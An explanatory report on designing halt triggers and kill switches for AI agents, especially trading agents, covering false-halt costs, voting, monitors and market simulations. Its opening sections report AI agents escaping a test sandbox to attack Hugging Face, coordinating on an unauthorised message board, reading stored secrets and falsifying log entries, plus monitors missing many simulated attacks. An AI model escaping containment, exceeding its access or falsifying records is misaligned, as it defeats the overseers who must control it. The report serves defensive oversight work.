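The most detailed public evidence on delay comes from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, it was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to isolate them, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped and, from 11 to 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

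METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to the agents' records.

OpenAI's incident report gives the following signals and responses, with times in UTC.

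| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | No halt reported |
| 27 June | Alert about unusual network scanning | On-call staff | Traced it to a hacking test and advised that stopping was unnecessary |
| 5 July | Alert after heavy agent activity brought down an internal server | Incident responders | Found that the server had been compromised, took it offline and revoked credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
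| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face staff | Linked the attack to OpenAI's agents and blocked the test |

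The first alert in the table came two weeks before the attack, and an internal team had seen forbidden internet access a month before that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Like Knight's 97 e-mails, these signals triggered no automatic action.

The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that scanning a network can look like part of the assigned work in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts proved harmless. A tripwire on hacking behavior would have fired constantly, but an alert for any connection beyond the test environment would have been much clearer, because the agents had no permission to make one.

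After the alert on 19 July, staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. At Hugging Face, agents had gone from running code on one machine to having administrative control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. But it found another version running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. It is now building a tool to halt tests across the company by task or type of agent.

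An early halt would have mattered because the number of agents involved grew quickly. METR found that on 8 July, within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. A tripwire on messages between supposedly isolated agents could have fired on the first such message.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's response or its planned fixes.

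For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a dead-man's switch that would end tests automatically if nobody on call answers. Thirty minutes is a large improvement on five and a half hours. But at Knight's average rate of loss, a 30-minute delay would cost $300 million, so a trading agent needs to be halted before anyone investigates the alert.

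The two investigations differ on whether the agents' records are reliable. METR found falsified entries, all on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. An operator can avoid relying on the agents' records by taking tripwire signals from the firewall or the broker.

### How much agent monitors catch

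A tripwire has to check every event, because the first forbidden one may be the only warning. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised one of its own risk ratings because of hacking incidents that all occurred in traffic where its monitor sampled only 0.2 percent. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would have a 1 in 500 chance of catching a single event. If each event were sampled independently, about 350 would have to occur for the monitor to have an even chance of catching at least one.

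In other tests, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when OpenAI's incident prompted a review of old records, the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The review covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A tripwire on the firewall would have caught the first connection without anyone reading a transcript.

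Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. This monitoring is offline, so it examines records after the agent has acted and can't prevent the first harmful action.

A monitor may fail to detect an attack that is in the data it checks. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that Anthropic had tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. It must have caught the other twelve between one and nine times each, so its overall detection rate was between 23 and 47 percent. Axios also writes that the monitoring caught 50 percent of malicious behavior. If that figure comes from the same test, it must be the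 share of attacks caught at least once.

The monitoring appendix of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report gives much higher detection rates. The monitor caught 91 percent of 187 invented runs with subtle attacks, 98 percent of 46 attacks from outside researchers, all 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute, and all five real runs that staff had edited to include an attack. The 40-attack test does not appear in that appendix, and Axios doesn't say which document it comes from, so the test's figures deserve less confidence.

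The difference may come from the difficulty of the attacks. Anthropic calls its evaluation an early pilot, and older models generated some of the material. The staff who edited the five real runs did not keep revising them to get past the monitor. Catching all five is also weak evidence, because at 95 percent confidence the true detection rate could be as low as 55 percent.

For an operator, the twenty attacks that the monitor never caught matter more than its average detection rate. If a monitor caught each attack half the time at random, running it twice would raise the detection rate to 75 percent. But running it again is unlikely to catch an attack that it has missed ten times out of ten. A different kind of check, such as a firewall rule or a limit in the broker gateway, might still catch that attack.

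## Weigh false halts against missed failures

Every check an operator adds catches some failures that the others miss, but it also causes additional false halts. Whether to add it depends on how often false halts and missed failures happen and how much harm each does.

### What each error costs

A false halt costs the profit the agent would have earned during the halt, but this is often the smallest loss. A halted agent also can't adjust its hedges. If it has sold options and holds shares to offset them, the number of shares it needs changes with the share price, so a position that was hedged in the morning may be badly exposed by the afternoon.

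A false halt and the restart that follows cause other problems. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, lists lost production, human errors while staff reset the plant, and a loss of trust that can lead staff to bypass the trigger. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add the strain on equipment from shutting down and starting up. They also note that a false activation can be dangerous in itself, as when an airbag inflates in a car that hasn't crashed.

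When a stop condition misses a failure, the agent can lose money or damage equipment. It can also hurt other people, such as investors who trade at prices it has distorted or staff who work near the plant. The operator may never have to pay for that harm, so triggers based only on the operator's own losses will be too loose.

The table gives an invented estimate for a trading agent.

| Cost of one false halt | Amount |
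|---|---|
| Lost profit | $3,000 |
| Price moves against unhedged positions | $9,000 |
| Staff time to investigate | $2,000 |
| A 2% chance of a $300,000 mistake on restart | $6,000 |
| Total | $20,000 |

For a missed failure, the operator should count only the loss that a halt would have avoided. If an unchecked failure would lose $2.5 million, and $500,000 of that is lost before a halt takes effect, the halt avoids $2 million.

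### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the agent has failed, given everything the trigger has measured. Let C_F be the cost of a false halt and C_M the loss that a correct halt avoids. Halting wastes C_F if the agent is healthy, which has probability 1 − p. Letting the agent run loses C_M if it has failed, which has probability p. Halting is cheaper on average when:

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

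Rearranging gives the rule:

halt when p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

With the costs above, the limit is 20,000 / 2,020,000, or about 1 percent. The operator should halt even an agent that is 98 percent likely to be working properly, because its 2 percent chance of failure is above that limit.

The rule treats every dollar as equally important, so an operator that would go bankrupt from a $2 million loss should halt at an even lower probability. The limits based on tolerable loss still apply whatever the rule recommends.

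### What an alarm means when failures are rare

To use the rule, the operator has to turn an alarm into a probability. Suppose the agent fails in one hour out of 10,000. The trigger detects 95 percent of failures and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of healthy hours. In a million hours there are 100 failures, of which the trigger catches 95. There are also 999,900 healthy hours, which produce about 1,000 false alarms. The probability that a given alarm is genuine is therefore:

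95 / (95 + 1,000) = 8.7%

This is well above 1 percent, so the operator should halt at every alarm, even though more than nine halts in ten will be false. Over the million hours, false halts cost $20 million and correct halts avoid $190 million in losses.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the agent fails in the first place.

| The agent fails in one hour out of | Probability that an alarm is genuine | Halt, if the limit is about 1%? |
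|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 8.7% | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | Roughly break-even |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | No |

Few operators know which row applies to them. If an agent has run for 10,000 hours without failing, its failure rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as three hours in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous running. A year or two without a failure is therefore a poor reason to ignore an alarm.

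When failures are rare, cutting false alarms helps more than catching the last few failures. In this example, raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 percent increases the probability that an alarm is genuine only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent. Cutting false alarms by 90 percent increases it to 49 percent.

### Choosing a threshold by its yearly cost

An operator can use the same costs to choose a threshold in advance. The earlier agent's busiest hour averages 100 orders when it is healthy and 160 when it has a software fault. Suppose the fault appears once a year and a false halt costs $20,000. The yearly cost is the total cost of false halts plus the losses on days when the trigger misses the fault.

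| Loss on each day the trigger misses the fault | Halt above 120 orders | Halt above 140 | Halt above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $794,000 | $118,000 | $27,000 |
| $2 million | $840,000 | $491,000 | $2.0 million |
| $20 million | $1.3 million | $3.9 million | $20 million |

The cheapest threshold is 160 in the top row, 140 in the middle and 120 at the bottom. The daily loss has to grow a thousandfold to move the best threshold from 160 to 120, so rough cost estimates are good enough for choosing one. But a bad choice is expensive. In the bottom row, the loosest threshold costs about 16 times as much as the tightest.

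### Combining triggers

An operator with several triggers can halt the agent when any one fires or only when several do. Process plants commonly use three sensors and act when two agree, which is called two-out-of-three voting. Each sensor and the logic that reads it are together called a channel.

Suppose each channel gives four false trips a year, each lasting an hour, and misses 5 percent of failures. The three channels together give 12 false trips a year. For one of these to halt the agent, either of the other two channels has to trip falsely within the same hour. Each has a 4 in 8,760 chance of doing so, since a year has 8,760 hours. The rate of false halts is:

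12 × 2 × 4 / 8,760 = 0.011 a year

This is about one false halt in 91 years. The voting misses a failure only when at least two channels miss it:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

The table compares this with other ways of combining the same channels.

| Halt when | False halts a year | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel fires | 4 | 5% |
| Any of three fires | 12 | 0.01% |
| Two of three fire | 0.011 | 0.7% |
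| Both of two fire | 0.004 | 10% |
| All three fire | 0.000003 | 14% |

Two-out-of-three voting is the only rule in the table that improves on a single channel in both columns. The gain depends on someone clearing each false trip quickly. If a channel stays tripped for a day instead of an hour, another channel has 24 times as long to trip as well, and false halts rise to 0.26 a year. False halts are also more frequent for an agent that runs only during US market hours. Four false trips a year in about 1,625 hours of trading give 0.06 false halts a year, or one every 17 years.

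### How a shared price feed destroys the gain

These calculations assume that the channels fail independently. Three loss triggers that read the same price feed do not, because one bad quote trips all of them at once. Ye includes such common causes in a formula for two-out-of-three voting:

false halts = 6 × (1 − β)² × λ² × T + β × λ

Here λ is the rate of false trips per channel, T is how long each one lasts, and β is the share of false trips that affect all channels together. With β = 0, the formula gives the 0.011 calculated above.

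| Share of false trips with a common cause (β) | False halts a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.011 |
| 0.1% | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.41 |
| 30% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 4 |

If the price feed causes one false trip in ten, false halts become 37 times as frequent, and nearly all of them come from the feed. If it causes every false trip, three channels are no better than one. Common causes also increase missed failures. If one miss in ten has a common cause, the voting misses about 1.1 percent of failures instead of 0.7 percent. If all misses do, it misses the full 5 percent.

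Engineers often estimate β with a scoring sheet. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), on nuclear plants, describes one with eight factors, each graded from A to E. The estimate is the total score divided by 51,000, and it ranges from 0.001 for an E on every factor to 0.3 for an A on every factor. Differences in design can therefore change β by a factor of 300, which matters far more to an operator than adding a fourth channel.

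The share can also differ between the two errors. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a stuck valve can't close when it should, but it can't close by accident either. They warn that a standard checklist for estimating β in dangerous failures may not suit false trips. Similarly, a wild quote from the price feed causes false halts, while a frozen price hides real losses. An operator should estimate the two shares separately.

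The obvious remedy is to give each channel its own data. One channel might value the account using the broker's prices and another using a direct feed from the exchange. A third might use the price of the agent's last trade, although this quickly becomes stale.

### When to require agreement

Voting suits channels that measure the same quantity, but not triggers, such as an order counter and a firewall tripwire, that detect different faults. It is better to vote within each group of measurements of the same quantity, then let any group halt the agent by itself.

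A test in a simulated market shows how voting can fail. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors for manipulative trading: a set of hand-written conduct rules, the ratio of orders to trades, and a statistical model trained on examples. They ran the detectors on honest trading programs and on manipulative order schedules that a search had tuned to evade the conduct rules. One of the honest programs was a large market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell.

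| Detector | Honest large maker flagged | Other honest sessions flagged | Manipulative sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct rules | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 2,400 |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 | 1,816 of 2,400 |
| Trained model | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 2,400 of 2,400 |
| Any of the three | 23 of 100 | 1 of 400 | 2,400 of 2,400 |

Halting on any alert would have flagged eight more of the maker's sessions than the trained model alone and caught no more manipulation. Requiring two detectors to agree would have been worse. The conduct rules never fired, so both of the other detectors would have had to flag a session to halt it. The totals imply that these two both flagged 14 of the maker's sessions, so requiring agreement would have spared the maker one false alert in a hundred sessions and missed a quarter of the manipulation.

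The two detectors use different formulas, but they overlap so much because the maker often replaces its quotes, which affects both.

The table also shows why an average false-alarm rate can mislead. Nandi and colleagues set the trained model's threshold to flag at most 5 percent of the honest sessions used for training. On new honest sessions, the model flagged 15 of 500, or 3 percent, but all 15 came from one maker's agents. Anyone operating those agents would see a false-alarm rate of 15 percent.

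If one in 1,000 of that maker's sessions were manipulative, an alert would have less than a 0.7 percent chance of being genuine, even with perfect detection. At the costs used earlier, that is too low to justify a halt. The perfect detection score is also a doubtful guide to real markets, because the model was trained and tested on the same kind of schedules. It relied most on the share of trades made with market orders, which every manipulative schedule used and the honest programs mostly avoided.

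### Graded responses

The trigger can warn a person, reduce the agent's positions, pause the agent by blocking new orders, or terminate the run. A milder response costs less when the agent is working properly but prevents less of the loss when the agent has failed. The figures below are invented and assume the same $2 million failure.

| Response | Cost if the agent is healthy | Loss avoided if it has failed | Best response when the probability of failure exceeds |
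|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | $100 | $200,000 | 0.05% |
| Reduce positions by half | $2,000 | $1 million | 0.24% |
| Pause | $10,000 | $1.6 million | 1.3% |
| Terminate | $20,000 | $2 million | 2.4% |

The last column applies the cost rule to each step up. Moving from a pause to termination costs an extra $10,000 if the agent is healthy and avoids an extra $400,000 if it has failed, so the move is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 10,000 / 410,000 = 2.4 percent. Without a milder option, termination was worthwhile from 1 percent. At that probability, terminating and doing nothing both cost about $20,000 on average, while halving the positions costs about $12,000.

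The 8.7 percent alarm still justifies termination. Graded responses help most with weaker evidence, such as a CUSUM at half its threshold or slippage slightly worse than normal.

A warning helps only if someone acts on it in time. The table assumes that someone will respond soon enough to prevent a tenth of the loss. For runaway orders like Knight's, a warning prevents almost none of the loss, so the trigger should go straight to a halt. An operator should also set a time limit on each step, so that an unanswered warning turns into a pause.

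### What order checks cost in TradeGauntlet

Blocking single orders is milder than any halt, but it still has a downside. Nandi and colleagues measured it with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, that traded in the simulated market in 12-minute sessions. Every minute, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, and then sent new orders. Some sessions had no checks. In others, code outside the model rejected any order that broke a limit.

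The only misconduct alerts came when a model that was making a market traded with itself by placing an order that matched one of its own older ones. Without checks, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions. The checks stopped it completely, but they also reduced the amount Sonnet both bought and sold by 3.2 lots a session (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 4.3), or about 15 percent.

Most of that cost probably came from a rule that prevented none of the alerts. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on how many price levels it could quote on one side, 16 would have traded with its own orders, and 9 exceeded a cap on the total size of its waiting orders. An operator who recorded the reason for each rejection could loosen the price-level limit and keep the other two rules, though that limit may still be useful against manipulation that Sonnet never attempted.

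A one-sentence reminder about conduct in the prompt cut Sonnet's self-trading to 2 sessions in 30, with no detectable loss of trading. The same reminder reduced Haiku's trading by 2.8 lots a session, although Haiku had already rarely traded with itself. A control with no detectable effect on one model's trading volume may therefore reduce another's, so an operator who changes models should measure the effect again.

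Trading volume is not always a good measure of that cost. Capping waiting orders at twice the normal market depth cut one patient market-making program's volume by 31 percent but did not detectably change its profit. Halving the cap shut out both large market makers almost entirely, and one of them lost all of its average profit. Because the cost can rise steeply as a limit tightens, an operator should test several settings before choosing one.

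These results come from a simulator with one traded instrument and a simplified order book, so the percentages may not carry over to a real market, but the method of running the same agent with and without each check does.

### Why Auto GCAS fires late

The US Air Force has decades of experience with triggers that users can switch off. Air Force Magazine reported that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, usually because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. The aircraft had six earlier warning systems. They often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or turned them off, and the accident rate did not change. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, had already identified too many nuisance warnings as the main weakness of such systems.

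The replacement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands the aircraft back. According to Skoog's 2009 briefing, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, its designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and preventing collisions third. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off if it interferes with their flying, and it can't prevent collisions when it is off.

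To find out what pilots would accept, the team had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the result a nuisance budget, which is the time between when a pilot would no longer object to a recovery and the last moment a recovery would still clear the ground. Pilots preferred a margin of about 1.5 seconds, according to Air Force Magazine, but the team designed the system to act with only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

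Firing that late did not require giving up much protection. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of accident on record. When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, the pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots since September 2014. These saves show that the system works in service, but calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

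C_F should therefore account for the chance that staff disable the trigger. Suppose each false halt carries a 1 percent chance that staff will switch the trigger off for the rest of the year. In the one-in-10,000 example, the trigger avoids about $1.7 million of losses a year, so losing it for an average of half a year costs about $830,000. One percent of that adds $8,300 to the cost of every false halt and raises the limit in the cost rule from 1 to 1.4 percent.

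Auto GCAS can also wait to intervene because it recovers the aircraft so quickly. A trading operator who can halt faster can likewise set a higher threshold, which reduces false halts with no loss of protection. In the earlier example of a loss limit, cutting the time to halt from eight seconds to three let the operator more than double the threshold without increasing the worst loss.

### Measuring both error rates

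An operator has to measure false halts and missed failures separately. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the system that NASA had designed for light aircraft. It prevented 98.5 percent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, a result that by itself would have made it look almost ready for use. But when they replayed the recorded tracks of more than 8,000 real flights, the system would have taken control unnecessarily in over 30 percent of them. Many of these false activations were near airports, where aircraft come close to the ground on purpose.

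Operators have four main ways to estimate these rates.

| Method | What the operator does | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Runs the trigger on the live agent but only records when it would have fired | False halts | Real failures are rare |
| Replay | Runs the trigger on old records, including past crises | False halts, and misses of past failures | The agent can't react to the halt |
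| Injected faults | Causes a fault on purpose in a practice account | Misses and delay | Covers only faults that someone has thought of |
| Live drill | Causes a harmless fault in the real system | Whether the whole halt works | Carries some risk |

**Shadow running** can't confirm a very low false-halt rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that two-out-of-three voting causes no more than 0.011 false halts a year, an operator would have to run it for about 270 years without a false halt. A more practical check is to record each channel's false trips, which happen about four times a year, and count how often two channels trip together. Even one coincidence in the first few years would suggest a common cause.

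**Replay** gives results much sooner, but they are reliable only if the records resemble the conditions the agent will meet. Nandi and colleagues tested manipulative schedules that had set off no conduct alerts on simulated prices. When they ran the same schedules on real prices with no order checks in place, alerts occurred in 16 to 23 of 30 sessions, depending on the setting. The real prices were two to four times as volatile over a minute. An operator who measures false halts on calm data could similarly underestimate how often they will occur in more volatile conditions.

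Replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a rejected order. To measure that, the operator has to rerun the agent in a simulator and let it make new decisions.

**Injected faults** measure how often the trigger misses. If the trigger catches a fraction r of failures, the chance that it catches n in a row is rⁿ. To claim at 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 99 percent, the operator needs enough faultless trials that a trigger with r = 0.99 would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

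0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The operator therefore needs 299 trials without a miss to claim that the trigger catches 99 percent of failures. A claim of 95 percent needs only 59 such trials, while 99.9 percent needs 2,995. If the trigger misses once, the operator needs 473 trials in total to claim 99 percent.

The trials have to vary, because a trigger that passes 299 trials with the same frozen price feed may still miss duplicate orders. The operator could list faults and randomly choose the type, size, time of day and market conditions for each trial. The 99 percent figure then applies to faults like those on the list.

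Other controls can also prevent a trigger from being tested. In Nandi and colleagues' simulator, one check limited an account's waiting orders on each side to twice the normal market depth, but the matching detector fired only at three times the normal depth. The detector could never fire with the check switched on, so the lack of alerts was not evidence of its accuracy. An operator should test each trigger in a practice account with the earlier checks switched off, and then test them all together.

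**Live drills** reveal problems that a practice account hides, such as an expired password or a broker that cancels orders slowly. The Auto GCAS flight tests are a useful model for keeping the risk small. According to Skoog, the team simulated every run before flying it. The first flights left at least four seconds to react before it would be too late to recover, and selected runs then reduced this to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds. The reductions stopped when the crew reached their comfort limit, and a control room could abort any run.

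A trading operator might first run a drill with a single share and a very low loss limit, then repeat it with larger positions while someone stands by to close them by hand. The operator can also time the whole halt during the drill, from the fault to the last cancelled order.

It also helps to have someone other than the trigger's builder design the tests, since a builder tends to test the faults the trigger was made for. Nandi and colleagues cite guidance suggesting that testing be independent of code development, from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. They acknowledge that their study lacked this independence, because the same project produced the strategies, the detectors and the labels.

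## Decide what happens when a trigger fires

Halting an agent stops it from making new decisions, but its positions, unfilled orders and equipment settings remain. The operator has to decide beforehand what should happen to them.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | New trading decisions | Open positions, and waiting orders that can still fill |
| Also cancel waiting orders | All trading | Open positions, including any that relied on a cancelled order for protection |
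| Sell everything | Losses from later price falls | The price of the sale, and anything that fails to sell |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The agent's commands | Any situation the simpler controller can't handle |
| Reduce the agent's authority | The actions the operator withdraws | Open positions, and whatever the agent may still do |

### Blocking, cancelling and selling

A kill switch usually combines the first two actions. *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, describes one that disables trading and cancels all resting orders (those waiting at the exchange). It leaves the agent's existing positions open.

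Suppose an agent holds 10,000 shares priced at $50. It has an order to buy 4,000 more at $48 and a stop order to sell the 10,000 if the price drops to $46. A trigger fires at $50, and the price then falls to $44. If left in place, the stop order would fill at $46. Selling all the shares as soon as the trigger fires would instead get an average of $49.50.

| Halting action | Result if the price stays at $44 | Result if it returns to $50 |
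|---|---|---|
| Block new orders only | −$56,000 | −$32,000 |
| Block, and cancel all waiting orders | −$60,000 | $0 |
| Block, and cancel only the purchase | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Sell everything at once | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |

Cancelling every order gives the worst result if the price stays down, because it also removes the stop order. An operator who relies on stop orders for protection should cancel only the orders that would enlarge a position.

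Selling looks best here because the sale goes through near $50. If buyers had withdrawn and the sale averaged $45, selling would lose $50,000. If the price then recovered, every other choice would have done better. A sale that far below $50 is most likely when many agents sell together.

### What happens when 400 agents sell together

Wang and Saxena simulated this case. They first measured how three language models traded a position of 300 shares. Each model received 108 market snapshots three times. The snapshots varied in recent price changes and included either no news or an unsourced report of an SEC investigation. DeepSeek's model and Google's Gemini sold every time they received the report, and OpenAI's Luna sold 77 percent of the time.

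The models differed more when there was no news. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases after a 6 percent fall if the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then built a market for a single share with a true value of $100. It runs for an hour in one-second steps, and each second the price changes by:

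price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ starts at $0.0004 a share and rises to as much as five times that when the price has been volatile over the last minute. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell when it is above. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, buying or selling with the probabilities measured for its model.

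One of three shocks arrives ten minutes in. The first, a fake headline, lowers the price by only 0.1 percent without agents. In the second, an outside seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. Value traders buy at that rate when the price is $2.50 too low, which is close to the 2.6 percent fall in the simulation. The third imitates the flash crash of 2010, with 220,000 shares sold in five minutes. By the same arithmetic, the price should fall by about $9.20, which matches the fall in the simulation.

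The simulation tests two main controls, both of which work without waiting for a language model to respond. The freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes if, within a minute, the price falls by more than three times its standard deviation in a calm market. The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. A third control, a news check, lets agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

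The table gives the average deepest fall below $100 over 50 runs, with 400 agents that trade like DeepSeek.

| Controls | Fake headline | Outside seller | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| News check only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
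| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

DeepSeek agents nearly double the 9.2 percent crash because they tend to sell once the falling price puts their positions at a loss. With Gemini agents the crash reaches 10.8 percent, while Luna agents don't deepen it. With hard limits alone, 6 percent of the headline runs still become flash crashes, because the agents sell on the news before any of them has lost 3 percent.

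Both controls leave the agent holding its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limit with a stop-loss that sells at the same 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The runs covered three models and three shocks, with 50 repetitions of each combination. The other 50 were probably the runs with Luna agents and the outside seller, where the price fell by only 2.6 percent and would not have reached the stop.

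The collapses are so severe because the agents can sell so many shares at once. Together, the 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the outside seller sells over ten minutes. Under the price rule, if they all sell in the same second, the price drops by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48, even before volatility raises λ. The first few sales lower the price enough to trigger other agents' stops, and those agents' sales trigger more. Adding the freeze didn't help in the 2010-sized crash because stop-loss sales bypassed it. All 150 runs collapsed.

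Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that a breached limit stop the agent from trading, not sell its position.

### The cost of freezing, and the limits of the simulation

The freeze also fires when nothing is wrong, because the agents' own trades can move the price enough to trigger it. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the share of time lost to these false halts is proportional to their number.

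| 400 agents in a calm hour | Freezes at 3 standard deviations | Time frozen | Freezes at 5 standard deviations | Time frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 10% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 40% | 1.5 | 25% |

The looser threshold reduces protection only slightly. With hard limits also on, the deepest fall in each shock stays within 1.5 percentage points of what it would be without agents. Extreme price moves are more common in a real market than in the simulation, which uses normally distributed noise, so false freezes would probably be more common too. If an operator runs only one small agent, though, its own trading would cause few of them.

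The simulated market favours holding over selling because the share's true value stays at $100, so the price always recovers after a shock. Wang and Saxena also tested a permanent 8 percent drop in value. Agents without controls pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 points behind those who held. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value. But holders still lost the 8 percent, and neither test includes a decline that continues for days.

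The simulation has only one asset, so agents can't hedge or move their money elsewhere. The number of agents needed for a crash depends on how heavily the share trades, and the figure of 400 is for a thinly traded share. The price rule probably exaggerates the collapses, because each extra share sold pushes the price down as much as the last. A real US exchange would also pause trading before a large company's share lost half its value.

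The freeze's benefit depends less on these settings. Across 15 versions of the market with different numbers of value traders, decision speeds and mixes of agents, the freeze and hard limits kept the deepest fall within 1.1 points of the level without agents. However, every agent in those runs used the controls. If one operator's agent freezes while hundreds of others sell, the crash still happens. A broker may also sell the frozen position if the account has borrowed money.

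### Reducing a position after the halt

A freeze leaves the position open, so an operator who can't afford to hold it through a steep price drop needs a separate program to reduce it gradually afterward.

In the simulation, about nine in ten runs with 200 DeepSeek agents had headline crashes. When each agent split its sale into four orders over one decision cycle, none did. With 400 agents, every run still crashed even with split orders. Gradual selling therefore helps an operator whose agents are a small part of the market, but it can't prevent a crash when too many others are selling.

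Selling a position also takes time. Suppose a share trades 2 million times a day, or about 5,100 shares a minute. A program limited to 5 percent of that volume needs 39 minutes to sell 10,000 shares. Those 39 minutes count towards the time to halt when the operator sets the loss threshold.

Positions with several parts are harder to close. Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that sells a put option with an exercise price of $100 and buys one at $95 for protection, collecting $1 a share. The pair can lose at most $400 per contract of 100 shares, but without the protective option the loss can reach $9,900. A halt between the two trades, or a liquidation that sells the protective option first, could leave the agent exposed to this larger loss. The closing program should buy back the sold option before it sells the protective one.

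The operator also needs a rule in advance for options that are close to expiry. An agent halted at lunchtime may hold contracts that expire before anyone has found the fault. In July 2026, contracts that expired on the day they traded made up 66.2 percent of S&P 500 index-option volume.

### Reducing authority: AllPath's drawdown breaker

*AllPath* describes a milder response: stopping an agent from changing its own strategy. The agent has run since August 2026 on a paper account, with live market prices but no real money. Ordinary code monitors its positions and applies its trading rules, and each night a language model reviews the day and proposes changes to those rules.

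For the first two and a half weeks, a person had to approve every change the nightly review proposed. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically after code had checked them for consistency. A drawdown breaker remained as a backstop. If the account fell too far below its peak, the breaker would send new changes back for human approval until a person reset it.

The breaker never fired in those five weeks, so nobody knows whether it would have helped. It is also designed to let the agent keep trading, so it does nothing about a bad rule already in place. An operator could add a second limit that blocks new orders. For instance, changes could require approval at a 5 percent drawdown, and new orders could be blocked at 10 percent.

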